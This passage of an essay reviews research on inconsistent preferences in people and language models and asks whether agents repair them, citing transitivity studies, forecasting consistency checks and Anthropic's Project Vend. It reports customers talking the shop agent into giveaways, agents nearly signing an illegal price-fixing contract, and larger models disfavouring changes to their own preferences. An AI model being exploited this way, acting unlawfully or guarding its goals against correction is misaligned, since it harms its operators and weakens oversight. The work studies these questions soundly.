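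These choices were hypothetical. Ellis and Freeman (2020) report in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that when Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the problem with real incentives, 28% of subjects still chose the worse combination and 11% chose the one that beats it.

Ellis and Freeman used three experiments, on investing, sharing money with others, and shopping for fictitious goods, to measure how common narrow bracketing is. Each decision had several parts, but only the total affected what people received. Narrow bracketing best described 73% of subjects, while 14% took the whole decision into account and 5% were in between. Many of the narrow bracketers had consistent preferences within each part, so they would have passed a revealed preference test applied only to the parts.

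Narrow bracketing can also change how much pay people want for the same work. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, paid online workers to decode strings of letters. Some workers chose between decoding 15 strings in total and decoding 30, and wanted an average of $2.88 more for decoding 30. Others were required to decode 15 and could choose to decode 15 more, for which they wanted an average of $2.07. The total work and pay on offer were the same in both cases, so an employer could save an average of 81 cents per worker by presenting the offer the second way.

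The limits on computation that Camara studied don't excuse these workers, who only had to add 15 to 15 and combine two small payments.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann also tried to draw attention to the required work by telling workers that the extra strings would come after it. In one version of the choice, this raised the average wage workers wanted from $2.70 to $2.96, but the evidence for any effect was weak. This study and Ellis and Freeman's both paid people for one randomly selected decision, so subjects never experienced a series of losses that might have taught them to add the parts together.

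Tversky and Kahneman's subjects readily agreed on the better gamble once someone had added up the choices for them. Narrow bracketers may therefore need only a reason to add up their choices themselves, but a $10 loss or an underpaid job doesn't clearly reveal the mistake that caused it.

### From people to other agents

The experimenters in the money-pump studies made inconsistencies easy for subjects to notice. They chose bets likely to expose them, put the conflicting answers side by side and took the subjects' money within minutes. Subjects in the auctions and the work experiment had no such help, and mostly stayed inconsistent. A machine that can search the record of its own choices might not need that help, so people's failure to notice their inconsistencies is weak evidence that a machine would miss its own.

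The experiments better support the claim that an agent will respond to a loss it can trace to its own answers. But the people in them already cared about money and may also have cared about looking sensible to the experimenter. An artificial agent might not share these concerns.

Changing an answer is also much easier than rewriting a preference. Someone who names a lower price for a long-shot bet risks very little and can name a higher one tomorrow. We therefore can't infer from people's readiness to lower a price whether an agent would risk a bad edit to its own code.

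Omohundro's last step, in which repairs continue until all four axioms hold, goes well beyond what these experiments tested. Chu and Chu's subjects learned to price three pairs of bets consistently, but they could still have made the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox afterwards.

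## Do today's language models have inconsistent preferences, and do they repair them?

Experimenters can distinguish a language model's occasional errors from inconsistent preferences by repeating each choice many times. If the model has one stable ranking and sometimes makes errors, it should make them often when two options are nearly tied and rarely when they are far apart in value.

Let p(A, B) be the share of occasions on which the model picks A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that

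if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ max[p(A, B), p(B, C)].

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking, A is further above C than B is, so it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair from a set of 50 items on each of four tasks: which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people to sacrifice when a car is out of control. They used four wordings of each question, showed the items in both orders and labelled them with random letters.

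They measured each model's average shortfall from the condition and compared it with 1,000 simulated records of a chooser that has one ranking but makes random errors. In nearly every case, the model's shortfall was too large for random error to explain, even among answers to the same wording with the items in the same order. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B choosing whom to sacrifice.

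Some of the failures are true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A model can also fail the condition without a cycle. If it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, it falls 30 percentage points short but still usually ranks them A, B, C. A dean could profit from such a model by repeating an offer until the model made a mistake, but he could do the same to anyone who makes random errors.

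### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had several rankings and drew one for each answer. Such a model can resemble the company board of Alice, Bob and Carol. If it used each member's ranking a third of the time, it would pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

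To test the idea, they fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings to each set of choices. In most cases, it predicted choices in held-out pairings at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for half-lives and the sacrifice dilemmas. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to 4.9. It was about 2.6 for the pooled answers of many people to the same sacrifice dilemmas. The most common human ranking protected children and pregnant women, while another protected doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Language models learn from text by people who disagree in this way, so they could plausibly pick up more than one ranking.

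But several rankings can't fully explain the shortfall. When OLMo 3 7B compared half-lives, the fitted model put all its weight on one ranking, yet the shortfall was 7.7 points larger than random error would produce.

Some of the conflicts are also about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Anyone could repair that conflict by looking up Denver's population. No fact settles which joke is funnier, so a model with conflicting rankings of jokes is in much the same position as the dean's candidate.

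### Coherent about content, erratic about presentation

Models look far more coherent when they choose between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a choice of portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Cycles were rare. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it usually preferred A to C as well. This held at least 95.7% of the time for eleven of the models, and 85.7% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

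The models were much worse at ignoring things that should make no difference. When the same portfolio was offered as both option A and option B, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals changed the odds of choosing one original over the other. The average score corresponds to a change in these odds of about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, the steadiest model, and a fifteenfold change for Gemma 4 31B.

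According to Buchanan and Foster, such a change mostly affects how strongly a model prefers a portfolio, and it changes the choice only when two portfolios are nearly tied. A trader who controlled the menu might still be able to exploit this by adding a bad portfolio and charging the model to switch, then removing the bad portfolio and charging the model to switch back. The paper mentions money pumps as a danger but does not report running one.

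The best-known evidence of coherence is in *Utility Engineering*, where Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The states came from a set of 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of states. The share of triples that formed cycles fell as models became more capable, and it was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

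A rate below 1% can still leave many cycles. Five hundred outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. But many of these cycles might involve nearly tied outcomes, which the model would pay very little to swap.

Larger models were also less coherent in one respect. Mazeika and colleagues found that they discounted future money more hyperbolically, as people tend to do. A hyperbolic discounter minds a short delay more when it is about to start than when it is far off, so it can abandon its own plans, as Laibson's consumer did.

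### How all three results can be right

Gemma 4 31B took part in both of the 2026 studies, and it looks coherent or incoherent depending on the test.

| What the researchers tested | Result for Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|
| Rankings needed to fit its choices of cities, isotopes and people to sacrifice | One for each task |
| Rankings needed to fit its choices of jokes | About three |
| Chains of preferences among portfolios that closed without a cycle | 96.8% |
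| Choice between two identical portfolios | One letter almost every time |
| Effect of adding a worse portfolio | About a fifteenfold change in the odds |

Part of the explanation is that researchers remove some inconsistencies before they look for others. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged the results before they checked for cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also combined both orders. This makes sense for learning what a model thinks of the content, but a trader chooses the order of an offer, and the model has to respond to the offer in that order.

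The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a model can rank portfolios consistently with a simple formula, and no comparable formula exists for jokes. Each portfolio consists of two numbers, its return and its risk, so the model can score it by subtracting a penalty for risk from the return.

Finally, the studies used different standards. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than both the absence of cycles and the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the random variation differ between outcomes. Suppose A is always worth 2 and B always worth 1, while C is worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The agent always picks A over B, and picks B over C 54% of the time, but picks A over C only 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick A over C every time, even though the average values give a single ranking. The 2026 test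 therefore rules out a single ranking with the same random error for every item, but it doesn't show that no single ranking could fit.

None of the three studies could detect a gap in a model's preferences, because a model that must answer A or B will give an answer even if it cannot compare the two.

### Does any of this affect what models do?

Buchanan and Foster argue that favouring a letter is harmless, because the models do it only when the portfolios are the same. Some other models choose by position even when the options differ. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for the results. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model,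 still picked the larger sum about half the time, because it was responding to the position of the options. Only the strongest commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

Answers to hypothetical questions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters on different subjects. The models' stated preferences often matched their behaviour, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning.

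### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that they talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, persuaded it to lower prices it had already quoted, and got some items for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Claudius also priced metal cubes without research and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also missed easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online and Claudius only promised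 to keep the request in mind.

One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

With a customer's help, Claudius decided to change, which is the fourth step of Omohundro's argument, but the change did not last. Anthropic does not say exactly why. It describes learning and memory as substantial challenges for the shop. It also suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and announcing a new policy did not change that training.

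Most of this looks like bad bargaining rather than inconsistent preferences. An agent with coherent preferences will still lose money if it quotes prices without checking its costs. It will also give discounts if it cares more about pleasing customers than about profit, and then it fails at its assigned job but loses nothing by its own standards. Buying and reselling the cubes resembles a money pump, since the shop began and ended with cash and had less of it afterwards. But a money pump works on an agent that can see the terms and still accepts them, and Claudius set the price without knowing what the cubes would cost.

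The return of the discount codes is the best candidate for a real inconsistency. Claudius seemed to prefer ending discounts when it discussed the shop's finances and granting them when a customer asked. If so, it resembled Laibson's consumer. But it may have forgotten its plan to end them. Showing it the plan and the item's cost before each sale would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### What the developers changed

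The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The developers gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. They also rewrote its instructions. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before responding to a request for a new product.

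Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the agents were still willing to give money away when discounts were restricted. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

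Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. It's hard to know what caused this, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. Staff could still trick the shop. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids, until an employee warned them. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff was now chief executive.

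Anthropic did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping. Apart from the switch to newer models, its changes were more like rules that block exploits than repairs to preferences, and the developers imposed them.

Developers can also change a model's preferences directly by training it towards ones they have chosen. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and the other more cautious, and its choices then closely matched the targets. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

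### A program that removes contradictions

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on repair comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that estimate the probability of future events. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. An arbitrageur can profit whatever happens by betting on both sides of the contradiction. In the kind of betting market the researchers assumed, the guaranteed profit from these two forecasts is about one cent.

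Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, looks for such contradictions and removes them. Before answering a question, it asks the model related questions, such as whether the event will fail to happen. It then finds the consistent set of probabilities that would earn an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and uses that set as its forecast. In the example, it would lower 50% to about 45% and 60% to about 55%.

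A single correction may not make the forecasts consistent. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a reworded version and 70% for a rewording of that. If the program averages each forecast with the next, it gets about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. The program can then repeat the process on the corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues proved that if the forecasts eventually settle at values strictly between 0 and 100%, contradictions of this kind shrink towards zero.

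They tried the program on GPT-4o mini and checked the results for ten kinds of contradiction. The table compares the original forecasts with those after four rounds of correction. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| What the program corrected | Failures of that kind, before and after | Average guaranteed profit over all ten kinds | Brier score |
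|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 3.0 cents | 0.185 |
| An event and its opposite | 43% to 9% | 4.6 cents | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of a question | 27% to 3% | 2.6 cents | 0.175 |
| Both of the above | 43% to 6%, and 27% to 2% | 3.1 cents | 0.202 |
| A forecast and its average over the answers to a related question | 27% to 20% | 1.7 cents | 0.173 |

The program removed the contradictions it looked for, most successfully those between an event and its opposite, but that correction made the model more exploitable overall. For instance, the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. The original forecasts failed a check of this kind 20% of the time, and the corrected ones failed it 65% of the time. The program had adjusted each forecast by looking only at its opposite, so nothing kept it consistent with forecasts about combinations of events. Omohundro's last step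 requires repairs that don't create new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. This correction was sound for the flaw it targeted but didn't meet that requirement.

Accuracy improved slightly with some corrections and got worse with others, and Paleka and colleagues concluded that there was no reliable gain. This is a little surprising, because across models the more consistent forecasters were generally also more accurate. But better models may be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. A forecaster who knows nothing can also be consistent, since answering 50% to every question passes all three checks that the program corrected for.

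One round of correcting all ten kinds of contradiction would take 49 calls to a language model per question and cost about 2 cents. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four rounds would take more than five million calls and cost about $2,500 per question. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few of the corrections.

The experiment is about beliefs, but an agent with consistent beliefs can still have cyclic preferences. The program also did not change GPT-4o mini itself, so the model would still give the old contradictions if questioned directly. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the corrected forecasts, which would build the changes into the model.

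### The experiment that is missing

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that ran a money pump on an AI agent and recorded whether the agent changed its preferences afterwards. Nor does anyone seem to have shown a model a cycle in its own stated preferences and tracked whether it revised them permanently.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which its preference between them had flipped, and measured how it valued that future. Larger models tended to be more averse to futures that reversed their strong preferences. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will guard their goals, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that it does not show models resisting changes in practice. The reversals were also arbitrary, and a model might respond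 differently to a change that would stop it from losing money.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could find a cycle in a model's choices, give the model an account with money in it, and lead it around the cycle through trades that lose it money. A second copy would make the same choices without the trades, as one group of subjects did in the 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien. This would separate the effect of losing money from that of practice. Both copies would then face the old choices again, along with other cycles that nobody had exploited. A model's weights do not normally change during use, so the researchers would have to repeat the choices in a new session, with and without any notes the model had saved, to find out whether any change outlasted the conversation.
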